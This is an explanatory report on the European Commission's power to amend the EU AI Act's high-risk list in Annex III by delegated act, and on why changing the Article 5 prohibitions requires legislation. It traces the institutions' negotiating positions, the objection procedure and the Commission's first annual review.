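# The European Commission's power to change the AI Act's high-risk and prohibited lists

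## The two lists and the procedures for changing them

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and sorts AI systems by risk. Much of the sorting depends on two lists. Article 5 lists the AI practices that the Act prohibits. Annex III lists stand-alone uses that remain legal but count as high-risk, and anyone who sells or operates a system for one of these uses has many duties under the Act.

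The European Commission, the EU's executive, may add, modify or remove individual uses in Annex III on its own, subject to a veto. A new ban, or a whole new area of high-risk use, requires new legislation. The European Parliament, which citizens elect directly, and the Council, where ministers from the 27 national governments vote, must both agree to it. Those who want to give the Commission more power argue mostly that AI products appear faster than EU laws do. Opponents respond that outlawing a technology or imposing duties on a new industry is a political decision that the legislature should make.

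If only legislation can change the lists, a company selling software for a use that neither list covers will have a long public negotiation in which to lobby and prepare. If the Commission can act alone, the company may have a few months between the final text and a binding rule. Someone badly affected by the software has roughly the opposite interest, because the Act's protections for people subject to high-risk AI begin only once the use is on the high-risk list.

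### What follows from being on each list

Article 5 originally banned eight AI practices. Two are the use of manipulative techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, where either causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The others are social scoring; predicting from profiling alone that someone will commit a crime; untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases; emotion recognition in workplaces and schools; biometric categorisation that infers traits such as race or political opinion; and, with exceptions, real-time biometric identification by police in public spaces. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, added two bans, on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate material ("nudification") and on those that generate child sexual abuse material. Both have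 applied since 2 December 2026.

Breaking a ban carries the highest fines in the Act. Under Article 99, they can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small and medium-sized companies, whichever is lower). For most breaches of the high-risk duties, the maximum is €15 million or 3%. The bigger difference is probably that a company can keep selling a high-risk product if it pays for compliance, but has to withdraw a prohibited product or change what the product does.

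The high-risk duties fall mainly on the provider, the company that develops a system or markets it under its own name. Before sale, the provider must manage risks, check the quality of its training data, write technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and test for accuracy and cybersecurity. It must then assess whether the system meets these requirements, in most Annex III areas without an outside inspector, and in most cases register it in an EU database. After sale, it must monitor the system's performance and report serious incidents. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must arrange human oversight, and public bodies and some private firms must also assess the effects on fundamental rights. Under Article 86, people significantly affected by a decision can demand an explanation of the AI system's role in it, for nearly all Annex III uses.

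These high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus postponed them for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. One reason was that technical standards were late, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline that its research service last updated in October 2026.

### How Annex III is built

Annex III has two levels: eight areas and, within each area, the specific use cases that make a system high-risk. The areas are biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. The full text is in *Annex III* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a site run by the non-profit Future of Life Institute.

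Employment, the fourth area, has two use cases. Point 4(a) covers AI systems for recruiting or selecting people, and the European Commission's *Employment* page gives an automated job matching and ranking tool as an example. Point 4(b) covers systems for decisions about people already in work, such as promoting or dismissing them, allocating tasks based on their personal traits, and monitoring their performance. An AI system that plans orders for the staff canteen operates in a workplace but matches neither use case, so it is not high-risk. A system that does match can still be exempt under Article 6(3) if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The Commission may adjust the conditions of that exemption by the same kind of measure it uses for Annex III.

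The Commission can add uses within the annex's eight areas, but it cannot add a ninth area or widen an existing one. For example, it could add a point 4(c) for a new use of AI in employment, provided that the risk is at least equal to that of the uses already in the annex, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7* sets out. AI that matches people on dating sites fits none of the eight areas, so only Parliament and Council could make it high-risk, however much harm it did.

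The two lists also sometimes cover different uses of the same technology, so a change to one alters the reach of the other. Emotion recognition is the clearest case. According to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), its first yearly review of both lists, Article 5 bans the technology at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons, while all other uses count as high-risk under the biometrics area. Extending the ban to border control, as some respondents to the Commission's consultation wanted, would therefore move that use from the high-risk list, which the Commission can edit, to the prohibited list, which it cannot.

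### Delegated acts and the alternatives

The Commission can amend Annex III by delegated act, a binding measure that supplements or amends non-essential parts of an EU law under a power granted by that law. Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), which is the legal basis for delegated acts, the law granting the power must explicitly define the power's objectives, content, scope and duration, and it may not delegate the essential elements of an area (European Union, 2016). Essential elements are the parts of a law that involve basic political choices. The treaty does not define the term, so the EU's Court of Justice has had to work out its meaning case by case.

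Parliament and Council treated the use cases as non-essential when they gave the Commission the power to change them. That treatment is open to question, because a new use case can impose large costs on an industry. The best defence is that the legislature had already made the political choices when it picked the areas, fixed the duties and set the level of risk that justifies those duties, which leaves the Commission to apply criteria to new facts. The strength of this defence depends on how much discretion the criteria leave.

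Under the ordinary legislative procedure, by contrast, the Commission only proposes legislation. Parliament and Council can each rewrite the proposal, and it becomes law only when both agree on the same text, which they usually settle with the Commission in closed negotiations called trilogues. The procedure is slow on average, but its length varies widely. The AI Act took from 2021 to July 2024, while the Digital Omnibus, a narrower text, took about eight months, from the Commission's proposal on 19 November 2025 to publication on 24 July 2026.

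Implementing acts are one of two other Commission instruments that are easy to confuse with delegated acts. They help national authorities and companies apply a law in the same way across the EU, but they cannot change it. According to the Council of the European Union's *Implementing and delegated acts*, committees of national experts review the drafts and can block them in some cases, but Parliament cannot block them. Under the AI Act, the Commission uses implementing acts to set, for example, the detailed rules for regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised settings for testing new systems.

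Guidelines are weaker still, because they give the Commission's reading of the law and bind neither companies nor courts. The Commission published draft guidelines on what counts as high-risk on 19 May 2026, with discussion and examples for Annex III, and took comments until 23 June (Data Protection Report, *Is my use case a high risk AI system*, 2026). A company unsure whether its product falls under point 4(a) will probably consult these first, so a broad reading of a use case can bring in products without any amendment to the list. But guidelines cannot add a use that the wording of Annex III leaves out, and the Commission needs a delegated act to do that.

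### The Article 97 procedure

Article 97 governs every delegated act under the AI Act. It names each provision that empowers the Commission to adopt one, and Article 5 is not among them. The European Commission's *Article 97* page has the text as amended by the Digital Omnibus.

Before adopting a delegated act, the Commission consults experts from each member state, who advise but have no vote. Parliament and Council receive the documents at the same time as these experts, and their own experts may attend the meetings. Once the Commission adopts the act, it notifies both institutions at once, which starts a three-month period for objections. Either institution can extend this period by another three months. The usual period, including in the EU's Machinery Regulation, is two months. The act enters into force if neither institution objects by the deadline, or earlier if both tell the Commission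 that they will not object. Parliament and Council can reject a delegated act but cannot amend it, so they must accept or reject the whole act even if they dislike only one line.

Either Parliament or the Council can block the act by objecting, but the voting thresholds make this hard. Parliament needs a majority of all its members, currently 361 of 720, so abstaining or staying away has the same effect as voting against the objection. In the Council, the European Union's *Article 238* (2016) sets a stricter threshold than usual for votes that do not concern a Commission proposal. An objection needs the support of at least 72% of member states, which EU Reporter put at 20 countries, representing at least 65% of the EU's population.

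Ordinary legislation, by contrast, needs votes in favour from 15 states with 65% of the population, and four states can block it if they hold more than 35% of the population. For governments to block a delegated act, 20 states have to vote against it, so eight that decline to do so can save it. The same proposal, with the same support among governments, could therefore fail as legislation and pass as a delegated act. This matters more to the argument over the Commission's power than the difference in speed, because delegation changes which measures pass.

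The EU's taxonomy, its classification of sustainable investments, shows how the thresholds work in practice. Genicot, in *European Commission welcomes adoption of first delegated act on EU taxonomy*, reported that a dozen member states, including France, had opposed that act, which was still due to apply from 1 January 2022. A later act classed some gas and nuclear investments as sustainable, and in July 2022 Parliament voted on whether to object. The Club of Rome's *Large number of MEPs object to the inclusion of gas and nuclear* (2022) described the objection as narrowly missing the required majority, by 75 votes. But with 278 members for the objection and 328 against, it would also have failed under a simple majority, so the result is weaker evidence of a high threshold than that description suggests.

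Parliament or the Council can also revoke the delegation at any time, with the same majorities. Revocation does not affect delegated acts already in force. If Parliament revoked the power because it disliked a new use case, that use case would stay on the list, and the Commission could no longer remove it by delegated act.

The power runs for five years from 1 August 2024. The Commission must report on it at least nine months before the term ends, so by about the end of October 2028. The power then renews automatically for another five years unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal at least three months before the term ends, a deadline that falls in spring 2029.

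It is less clear when the Commission can start using the power. Article 7 is in a part of the Act that applies from 2 December 2027 "as regards" Annex III systems, and artificialintelligenceact.eu shows that date at the head of the article. If the date applies to Article 7, the Commission will have only about 20 months of the power's first term in which to use it. One could also argue that the date does not apply, because Article 7 regulates the Commission and not AI systems. The Commission's first review somewhat supports this second reading, since it describes monitoring and revision under the Act as applying even before the high-risk rules do, though that description is not a legal argument.

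The table sets out the procedure for each kind of change. Every procedure starts with the Commission adopting a delegated act or proposing a law, so the Commission can prevent a change by doing nothing.

| Change | Procedure | Who can stop it once the Commission has moved |
|---|---|---|
| New use case in an existing area | Delegated act | Parliament (361 members) or Council (20 states with 65% of the population), by objecting in time |
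| Removal of a use case | Delegated act | Parliament or Council, with the same majorities |
| New area | Ordinary legislative procedure | Parliament or Council, by withholding agreement |
| New ban | Ordinary legislative procedure | Parliament or Council, by withholding agreement |

### The review calendar

Article 112 of the AI Act requires the Commission to assess once a year whether Annex III and the list of prohibited practices need changing, and to send its findings to Parliament and Council. By 2 August 2028, and every four years after that, the Commission must also report on whether to extend the areas in Annex III or add new ones. The first annual review, dated 20 May 2026, therefore left out the areas. It gave 2026 as the due date for the next annual review as well.

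For these reviews, the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, must develop an "objective and participative methodology" for judging risk, and the Commission must take into account the views of Parliament, the Council and the board of national AI authorities. Article 112 requires the Commission to propose amendments only "if necessary", and the Commission decides whether they are. It can also propose changes, such as adding a ninth area, without waiting for a scheduled review.

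The Commission must assess both Annex III and the Article 5 bans every year, but only until the delegation under Article 97 ends, even though it has no delegated power over the bans. If Parliament or the Council let the delegation lapse in 2029, the Commission would lose its power to change the use cases in Annex III and would no longer have to review Article 5 every year.

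## What the EU institutions, industry and civil society asked for

The AI Act's division of power is a compromise between three texts. The Commission proposed the law on 21 April 2021, the Council settled its position on 6 December 2022, and Parliament adopted its own on 14 June 2023. All three let the Commission add high-risk uses, but not bans, by delegated act. The institutions disagreed about how long the power should last and whether the Commission should be able to add new high-risk areas, remove uses from the list, or update the definition of AI.

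Article 7, on changes to Annex III, has kept its number since 2021. Since then, the rules on delegated acts have moved from Article 73 to Article 97, and the review duties from Article 84 to Article 112.

### The Commission's proposal

Under Article 7 of the European Commission's *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021), the Commission could add a system to Annex III if it was intended for use in one of the annex's eight areas and its risk to health, safety or fundamental rights was at least as severe and probable as the risk from systems already listed. The proposal gave eight criteria for judging this risk, including how widely the system is used, whether it has already caused harm, and whether those affected can opt out of the result or reverse it.

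The Commission did not ask for the power to remove uses from the high-risk list, so a use that turned out to be harmless would have stayed on it until Parliament and the Council legislated. This is hard to reconcile with the usual argument for delegation, that the list should be updated as evidence emerges, because evidence can also show that a risk is smaller than lawmakers feared.

The delegation had no end date, although Parliament or the Council could revoke it. The Commission was to assess every year whether Annex III needed amending, but it proposed no such review for the bans.

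### The Council's position

National governments began with the lists in November 2021, when the Slovenian presidency presented a first partial redraft. The Council of the European Union (2021) described it as covering Articles 1 to 7 and the first three annexes, with related changes to later articles, including 73 and 84. The French and Czech presidencies continued the work, and the member states' ambassadors unanimously backed the result on 18 November 2022.

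The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) kept the Commission's two conditions for adding systems to the high-risk list word for word. It added one criterion to the assessment, the likely benefit of the use to individuals or society, which would give the Commission a reason to leave a risky but useful system off the list.

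The Council also gave the Commission the power to delete a system from the list if the system no longer posed significant risks and deleting it did not lower the overall protection of health, safety and fundamental rights under EU law. The Council presented these conditions as a safeguard for fundamental rights. Read literally, the second condition is hard to meet, because removing a system from the list nearly always ends duties that protect someone.

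Governments also edited Annex III themselves. They added critical digital infrastructure and life and health insurance, and deleted police detection of deepfakes, crime analytics and the verification of travel documents. Public authorities use all three of the deleted tools, so governments have their own interest in how far the law enforcement and migration areas reach. They would have the same interest when voting on a delegated act in those areas.

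The Council introduced the renewable five-year term that the final Act kept. It also wanted the Commission to review Annex III only every two years, until the delegation ended. It did not ask for a review of the bans.

### Parliament's position

Parliament wanted to give the Commission the most power over Annex III. Its amendments would have let the Commission add or modify "areas or use-cases" and removed the condition that a new system must fall within an existing area (European Parliament, 2024). The Commission could then have created a ninth area by delegated act, for example for dating sites, subject only to a veto.

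Parliament tightened the risk test by requiring a "significant" risk of harm to health and safety. A new entry could instead qualify through an adverse impact on other protected interests, but in either case the risk still had to be at least equal to that of the systems already listed. Parliament also widened the test by adding the environment, democracy and the rule of law to the protected interests. A system for influencing voters might have qualified because of its effect on elections, even if nobody could show that it had violated a particular person's rights.

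It also added assessment criteria, including the system's autonomy, the data it uses, its potential for misuse, and its general capabilities "independent of its intended purpose". The Commission's approach starts from the use the provider intends, but the last criterion would have let the Commission also consider what else a system could do.

Parliament was less strict than the Council about removals. It wanted to let the Commission remove a use case once the use case no longer met the conditions for being added, without a separate check that overall protection would stay the same.

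In return, Parliament wanted the Commission to work more openly. The Commission would have had to hold public consultations and publish their results and its final assessment. It would also have had to consult the AI Office and, where relevant, affected groups, industry, independent experts, employers' organisations, trade unions and civil society. Parliament, the AI Office and national authorities could each have asked the Commission to reassess a system's classification. The Commission would then have had to publish reasons for its decision, which would have made it harder to block a change by doing nothing.

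Parliament accepted the same five-year term as the Council, although its committee draft of 21 October 2022 had still left the term unlimited. That draft also contained a concession to companies, based on an amendment from the liberal Renew group. If a delegated act added or changed obligations and a transition period was necessary, the period had to be at least 24 months. A new use case could then have taken more than two years to bind anyone, and delegation would have lost much of its speed advantage. The clause was gone by June 2023.

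### Whether Parliament asked for power over the bans

The text Parliament adopted does not support the claim, made in some accounts of the negotiations, that Parliament wanted the Commission to update the bans by delegated act.

During the negotiations on the Act, Parliament rewrote Article 5 in Amendments 215 to 231. It added bans on using biometrics to sort people by sensitive traits, predicting crime from profiling, scraping facial images, and using emotion recognition in policing, border management, workplaces and schools. It also extended the ban on live biometric identification in public spaces beyond the police and deleted the exceptions for police use. None of these amendments gives the Commission a power to change the list. Four of the eight bans in the Act as originally adopted were missing from the Commission's proposal and correspond, mostly in narrower form, to bans in these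 amendments.

The provisions on delegation support the same conclusion, though Parliament's Article 73 is weak evidence for it. That article lists the articles that grant delegated powers and leaves out Article 5, but the list is unreliable. It still includes Article 4, which Parliament had deleted, and it omits two powers that Parliament had just created, one to remove use cases and the other to clarify the exemption for research.

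Article 84 is better evidence, because there Parliament directly addressed changes to the bans. Parliament's text required the Commission to assess once a year whether Annex III, the bans and a list of systems with transparency duties needed amending, and to send its findings to Parliament and the Council. If it found that the Act needed changing, the Commission had to submit "appropriate proposals", meaning legislative proposals. Parliament had expressly granted a delegated power to amend Annex III in Article 7, and it could have used the same words for the bans in Article 5.

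The October 2022 draft attributes the review of the bans to amendments by individual members, including some from The Left and from the centre-left Socialists and Democrats. In committee, these amendments became a duty to review, and the full Parliament adopted nothing stronger. The mistaken account may come from Article 84, where Parliament put both lists in one review clause even though it wanted the Commission to have delegated power over only one.

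### The deleted power over the definition of AI

The Commission's 2021 proposal contained an indirect way to widen the bans. It defined an AI system as software developed with at least one of the techniques listed in Annex I. Article 4 let the Commission update that list by delegated act to keep up with the market and the technology, as long as new entries had characteristics similar to the existing ones. The list covered machine learning; logic- and knowledge-based approaches, such as expert systems; and statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods.

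The power to list new techniques had no risk test, and it would have reached further than the power over Annex III. Adding one technique would have extended the whole Act, including the bans in Article 5, to software built with it. If a public authority scored citizens with software built on an unlisted technique, the Commission could have brought it under the social scoring ban by listing that technique, without changing the ban's wording.

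The Council deleted Annex I and the delegated power. It narrowed the definition to machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches, which left out the statistical methods, and explained both terms in the preamble. It let the Commission specify the technical elements of those two approaches by implementing act, which would have allowed the Commission to clarify the definition but not to add a third approach.

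Choosing an implementing act also moved control from Parliament towards governments. The Council said the reason was to keep the Act flexible and future-proof. But in the same document, it explained that an implementing act for general-purpose AI would let member states "keep the final say".

Parliament deleted Article 4 and Annex I in Amendments 212 and 708 and gave the Commission no replacement power. It instead defined AI by general features, as a machine-based system that operates with varying levels of autonomy and generates outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. It wanted the definition to stay close to the work of international organisations.

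The final Act follows Parliament's approach. Article 3 defines AI without a list of techniques, and the Commission can issue guidelines on the definition but cannot amend it. (The final Act's Annex I is an unrelated list of EU product laws.)

### What outside groups wanted

Civil society groups asked for the power over bans that Parliament left out. European Digital Rights (EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations), Access Now and more than a hundred other groups published the joint statement *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights* in November 2021. They objected that the proposal had no mechanism for updating the bans, and that the Commission could add high-risk uses only under the eight existing headings. They wanted the update mechanism for Annex III to also cover the bans, arguing that a rigid list could not respond to new technology and new risks to fundamental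 rights.

This request carried little risk for the groups when they made it. The mechanism in the Commission's proposal only allowed additions, so copying it to Article 5 would have let the Commission add bans but not remove them. After the Council and Parliament had both added removal powers to Article 7, copying the mechanism could have let a future Commission legalise a banned practice.

In a joint opinion of 18 June 2021, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor asked for regular updates to the high-risk lists, because they thought important uses were missing, such as setting insurance premiums. They also called for a general ban on the automated recognition of human features in public spaces. Both requests were mainly about what the lists should contain. The Council partly met the first request when it added life and health insurance to Annex III.

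DigitalEurope, an association of technology companies, pressed for a narrower definition of AI and clearer high-risk categories, so that firms could tell whether the Act covered them. This general argument for legal certainty supports drafting Annex III precisely, but it does not establish who should be able to amend it later.

### What each side gained and gave up

Trilogue negotiators were still discussing Articles 6 and 7 in autumn 2023. Before a session on 2 and 3 October, the Council of the European Union (2023) considered a compromise drawn from both institutions' texts. Under it, Annex III systems would be high-risk by default unless, exceptionally, they posed no significant risk. The institutions reached a political agreement that December. The table compares the three opening positions with the Act as adopted in 2024.

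| Could the Commission, or must it... | Commission, 2021 | Council, 2022 | Parliament, 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add use cases by delegated act | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Add areas by delegated act | No | No | Yes | No |
| Remove entries by delegated act | No | Yes, if no significant risk remains and overall protection does not fall | Yes, for use cases that no longer meet the test | Yes, on the Council's conditions |
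| Change the bans by delegated act | No | No | No | No |
| Apply a risk test to additions | Risk at least equal to listed systems | Same as Commission | At least equal, with a "significant" threshold and more protected interests | Risk at least equal to listed systems |
| Give up the power after a set term | No | After five years, unless renewed | After five years, unless renewed | After five years, unless renewed |
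| Review Annex III | Every year | Every two years | Every year, including areas | Every year; areas every four years |
| Review the bans | No | No | Every year | Every year |
| Update the definition of AI | By delegated act | By implementing act, within limits | No | No |

Parliament's main loss was its proposal to let the Commission add new areas. Its phrase "adding or modifying areas or use-cases" became "adding or modifying use-cases" in the final Article 7 (reproduced on euaiact.com as *Amendments to Annex III*), which also restored the condition that new uses must fall within a listed area. The final text removed the environment, democracy and the rule of law from the test. It also dropped the public consultations on each assessment and the right to demand a reasoned reassessment.

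Parliament secured the yearly review of the bans, the power to modify existing use cases, and criteria on data and autonomy. The final test omits severity and probability, which all three opening texts included. This probably changes little, because the Act adopted Parliament's general definition of risk, which combines the two.

The Council kept the high-risk areas closed and got its conditions for removal. It gave up its proposals for a two-year review cycle and an implementing power over the definition of AI. Its clause ending the reviews when the delegation ends also survived. The Council had written that clause for a review of Annex III alone, where the link makes sense, but the final text combined it with Parliament's review of the bans, which had no end date. This probably explains why the duty to review the bans would lapse along with a delegated power that does not cover them.

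The Commission lost the unlimited term for its delegated powers and the power to redefine AI. In exchange, it can modify and remove use cases, which it had not requested. It also gained a delegated power, absent from all the opening positions, to adjust the conditions under which an Annex III system is exempt from the high-risk duties. The Council had wanted implementing acts for that exemption, and Parliament had wanted guidelines.

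The exemption was the most useful result for companies, but they got no guaranteed transition period for new use cases. EDRi, Access Now and their allies got a yearly review of the bans instead of the update mechanism they had asked for.

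## Adding to the high-risk list by delegated act

Article 7 lets the Commission add a use case to Annex III if it falls within one of the annex's eight areas and is at least as risky as the uses already listed. The Commission can often settle the first condition by reading the area headings, but the second takes more judgement.

### The equivalent-risk test

Article 7 does not specify which existing entries a new use must match in risk. Annex III covers both lie detectors at the border and software that grades students, so a use could be as risky as the mildest entry but much less risky than the typical one. In its first annual review, the European Commission compared traffic-offence cameras only with other uses in the law enforcement area. Under that approach, adding a use is hardest in the areas where the existing uses are most dangerous.

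The Commission must take 11 criteria into account, which artificialintelligenceact.eu lists in full. Four describe the system: its purpose, how widely people use it, what data it processes, and how autonomously it acts. Three concern the people affected: whether they can avoid the outcome, whether it is easy to reverse, and whether they are in a weak position relative to the deployer. The other four are the harm already caused, the potential harm, the benefits, and the protection that existing EU law provides. Article 7 does not weight the criteria, and the Commission considers it has "a certain margin of discretion" in applying them. It could therefore leave a dangerous use off the list because, for example, data protection law already deals with the danger.

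"Significant concerns" about likely harm can count towards the test, even without proof that anyone has been hurt. Reports or documented complaints to national authorities can demonstrate these concerns. The Commission describes the threshold as a "demonstrable and comparable risk", which public concern alone does not meet. In practice, it has tended to look for evidence of actual harm. When one member state raised AI for personalised learning, the Commission concluded that systems for independent learners mostly did not meet the test, partly because it had found no incidents involving them.

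### Removing uses and changing the exemptions

To remove a use, the Commission must meet the Council's two conditions: the use no longer poses a significant risk, and removing it does not reduce overall protection. Unlike the comparative test for additions, the first condition is absolute, so a use could become less risky than everything else in the annex and still have to stay there.

The test for narrowing a use case is less clear. Article 7(1) applies the equivalent-risk test to modifications as well as additions. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) instead applies the stricter conditions for removals to amendments. If the Commission rewrote the credit-scoring entry to leave out small loans, Article 7(1) would require it to show that the systems still covered were risky enough, but not that small borrowers had kept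 their protection. The guidelines' reading avoids that result, but the wording of Article 7 does not clearly support that reading.

The Commission can also adjust the Article 6(3) exemption for systems that pose no significant risk. To be exempt, a system must perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of completed human work, detect departures from earlier decisions without replacing human review, or prepare for an assessment. The draft guidelines would exempt a tool that translates benefit applications, but not one that flags applications for possible fraud, because flagging can delay or block a payment.

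According to the European Commission's *Article 6* page, the Commission may add or modify these conditions under Article 6(6) if there is "concrete and reliable evidence" of Annex III systems that pose no significant risk. Under Article 6(7), it must delete a condition if similar evidence shows that removing it is necessary to maintain protection. No change may lower the overall level of protection.

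Both powers cover only the four conditions. The Commission cannot change the separate rule that a system is always high-risk if it profiles people, meaning that it automatically evaluates their personal data. It therefore cannot use these powers to exempt many of the tools that rank job applicants or borrowers. But the conditions apply across all eight areas, so one new exemption could free more systems from the duties than removing a use case would.

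### What the first annual review found

The Commission based its May 2026 review on consultations with member states, a public consultation and a search of incident databases. It proposed no change to Annex III.

The public consultation ran from 6 June to 18 July 2025 and drew 547 responses, including 150 from companies, 93 from associations and 56 from civil society organisations. About 20% suggested new or broader use cases or said new areas were needed. Most respondents did not support removing any use. The European Commission reported that a substantial number considered the list adequate but, according to a footnote, this included people who had not commented on the question. The share who considered the list adequate was therefore at most about 80%, and could be far lower.

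Many member states also saw no need for amendments, and seven confirmed this in writing. Their main reason was that the high-risk duties did not apply yet and the guidelines on them were not ready. That is a reason to wait, but it is little evidence of whether the list is complete.

The Commission relied mainly on the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor for evidence of harm. The monitor uses AI to collect incidents from public sources, mostly news coverage, and held 3,791 incidents from 1 January 2024 to 31 May 2025. Almost half fell outside the AI Act or were sufficiently covered by other EU law, and roughly 10% concerned AI in regulated products. The Commission also set aside hypothetical incidents and those that the Act's transparency rules probably addressed.

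About 30% remained for closer examination. Two thirds of these were relevant to the bans, which leaves roughly 380 incidents in the areas of Annex III. A substantial portion of those probably matched existing use cases. A "considerable number" fell within an area but did not clearly match any use case, and many of these involved political disinformation. The Commission gave no exact figures at this stage because the database's summaries were often too short for a firm classification.

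These incidents are reasonable evidence that certain kinds of harm occur. But Article 7 requires comparing how risky different uses are, and the incidents are poor evidence for that because nobody knows how often people used each system without incident. News coverage also favours visible harms. A deepfake of a politician attracts reporters, but a tenant turned down by a scoring tool may never learn that the tool exists. For the same reason, the lack of reported incidents involving learning software is weak evidence that it is safe.

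The Commission chose to keep monitoring several uses, including debt collection, AI companions, types of insurance that Annex III leaves out, and decisions on driving and firearms licences. It expects better evidence once enforcement begins. But enforcement will probably produce much more information about listed uses than about candidates for the list, because the high-risk rules on registering systems and reporting serious incidents don't apply to providers of unlisted systems. The Commission has asked national authorities to watch for unlisted systems, but they may have to rely largely on complaints and press reports.

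The Commission set no publication date for the next assessment, also due in 2026, and promised a report only once the assessment was final. The first report appeared ten months after the consultation closed.

### Three uses under Article 7

Landlords and letting agencies can use AI for tenant screening, which means ranking applicants for a home. Respondents to the consultation pointed out that Annex III does not clearly cover this. Annex III probably covers some of it. The draft guidelines treat housing as an essential private service. Under them, a credit score used to decide who gets a home is high-risk, even if a credit agency produces the score and the landlord only reads it. Public authorities' tools for allocating social housing are also high-risk.

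The high-risk list does not cover private screening of housing applicants for anything beyond their ability and willingness to pay, such as predicting which applicants will annoy the neighbours. The law firm McCann FitzGerald points out in its *Essential Services Spotlight* that a system is not high-risk just because it is used for an essential service. It must also match a specific use case on the list. But the essential services area does cover access to housing, so the Commission could add a use case for this kind of screening by delegated act.

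Whether the Commission can add tenant-screening tools to the list depends on the equivalent-risk test, and there is a strong argument that they meet it. Applicants need somewhere to live, they have less power than landlords, and a lost flat is hard to get back. A bad credit score can lead to the same refusal, and credit scoring is already on the list. The Commission would still need to find out how common tenant-screening tools are and how far discrimination and data protection law already restricts them.

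Traffic-offence cameras detect speeding, drivers on their phones or motorcyclists without helmets. In its review, the Commission accepted that they pertain to law enforcement but concluded that they were less risky than the law-enforcement uses already listed, mainly because they typically concern administrative offences, which have milder consequences than crimes. On this reasoning, they fail the equivalent-risk test and stay off the high-risk list, though new evidence of harm could change that.

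The draft guidelines, published a day before the date on the review, exclude administrative offences from the scope of the law enforcement point. If this exclusion limits the area itself and not just its current use cases, the cameras also fail the first condition, and only Parliament and Council could make them high-risk. However, national law's classification of an offence does not alone determine whether it is administrative. Courts also consider the nature of the offence and the severity of the penalty, so a camera that detects serious driving offences could fall within the area even if one that detects minor speeding does not.

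A member state and several respondents worried about mental-health chatbots that offer emotional support without being medical devices. The Commission found that most of these chatbots match no existing use case in Annex III, though some do, such as those with emotion recognition. Chatbots marketed as treatment are covered by medical device law. The Commission decided to collect more evidence before considering any amendment to the annex.

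More evidence may not help, because the area limit is probably decisive here. Annex III has no area for health or consumer wellbeing. The closest is access to and enjoyment of essential services, and the draft guidelines suggest that health care can be such a service. A support chatbot arguably affects the "enjoyment" of health care, but the existing uses in that area mostly concern who gets a service or on what terms, whereas a chatbot is itself the service. A court could well find that the Commission had read the area too broadly. If so, the Commission could not act alone, however strong the proof of harm, and Parliament and Council would have to widen the area or create a ninth.

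### The arguments about delegation

The usual case for delegation is that technology changes faster than legislation. For example, the original proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, and the EU added them after ChatGPT launched in November 2022 (Smuha, 2025, *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*). Parliament and Council could respond because they were still negotiating the Act, but today they would need a new proposal.

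Article 7 would not have solved that problem, though, because a general-purpose model is not a use case in one of the eight areas. Delegation is faster only for new uses that fit the existing headings, and even then the gain may be modest. The objection period alone can last six months, and the Digital Omnibus took only about eight. Both routes also need evidence first, and gathering it can take longer than either procedure. The Commission has its own delays too. Article 6(5) required it to issue guidelines on high-risk classification by 2 February 2026, but it had published only a draft by May.

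A second argument is that the Commission has more expertise than Parliament or national ministers. It has a specialised AI Office, and few parliamentary committees could sort through thousands of incidents. But the equivalent-risk test is only partly technical. Although experts can estimate how often a tenant-screening tool makes mistakes, they have no special authority on whether wrongly losing a flat is as bad as wrongly failing an exam. The Commission also drafts proposals for new laws, so its expertise is available under either procedure. Its expertise is therefore a better reason to have it assess the risks than to let it make the final decision.

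Companies have reason to prefer a stable list. A provider may spend years designing, testing and documenting a product, and adding a new use case to the list could impose duties it had not planned for. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission describes the list as exhaustive, so a provider whose product is not on it can at least rely on that until the list changes.

So far, legislation has unsettled companies more than delegated acts have. In the Digital Omnibus, the European Union postponed the Annex III duties and rewrote the definition of a safety component, while the Commission's review left Annex III unchanged. A delegated act can also make the law more predictable. If Annex III explicitly listed tenant screening, for example, landlords and software firms would depend less on how broadly "creditworthiness" is interpreted.

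The stronger objection is that the Act's transition rule, read literally, protects products launched before the high-risk rules start in December 2027, but not products launched later and then covered by a new high-risk use case. Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to the earlier products only if their design later changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities have a 2030 deadline to comply. If the Commission added tenant screening in early 2029, a screening tool launched in 2026 could continue unchanged, while a competitor launched in 2028 would have to comply. The Commission could soften this by giving the new entry a later start date, but Article 7 does not require it to.

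Supporters of delegation also argue that the objection period gives Parliament and Council enough control. Opponents can answer that the majorities are hard to reach and that neither institution can amend the act. A weak veto is easier to accept because the Commission cannot add new areas to the list, and so cannot regulate a whole new part of the economy on its own. But the veto does not help against inaction. If the Commission never proposes to list tenant screening, Parliament and Council have no act to object to. The Commission's first review suggests that it is at least as likely to do too little as too much.

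### When the Commission can start

The wording of the Digital Omnibus suggests that the Commission cannot amend Annex III before 2 December 2027, even though it has formally held the power to do so since August 2024. The Omnibus postpones the whole part of the Act that contains this power, Article 7, "with the exception of Article 6(5)", which requires the Commission to issue guidelines. Parliament and Council thus exempted one provision addressed to the Commission but not Article 7, which weakens the argument that the delay concerns only companies' duties.

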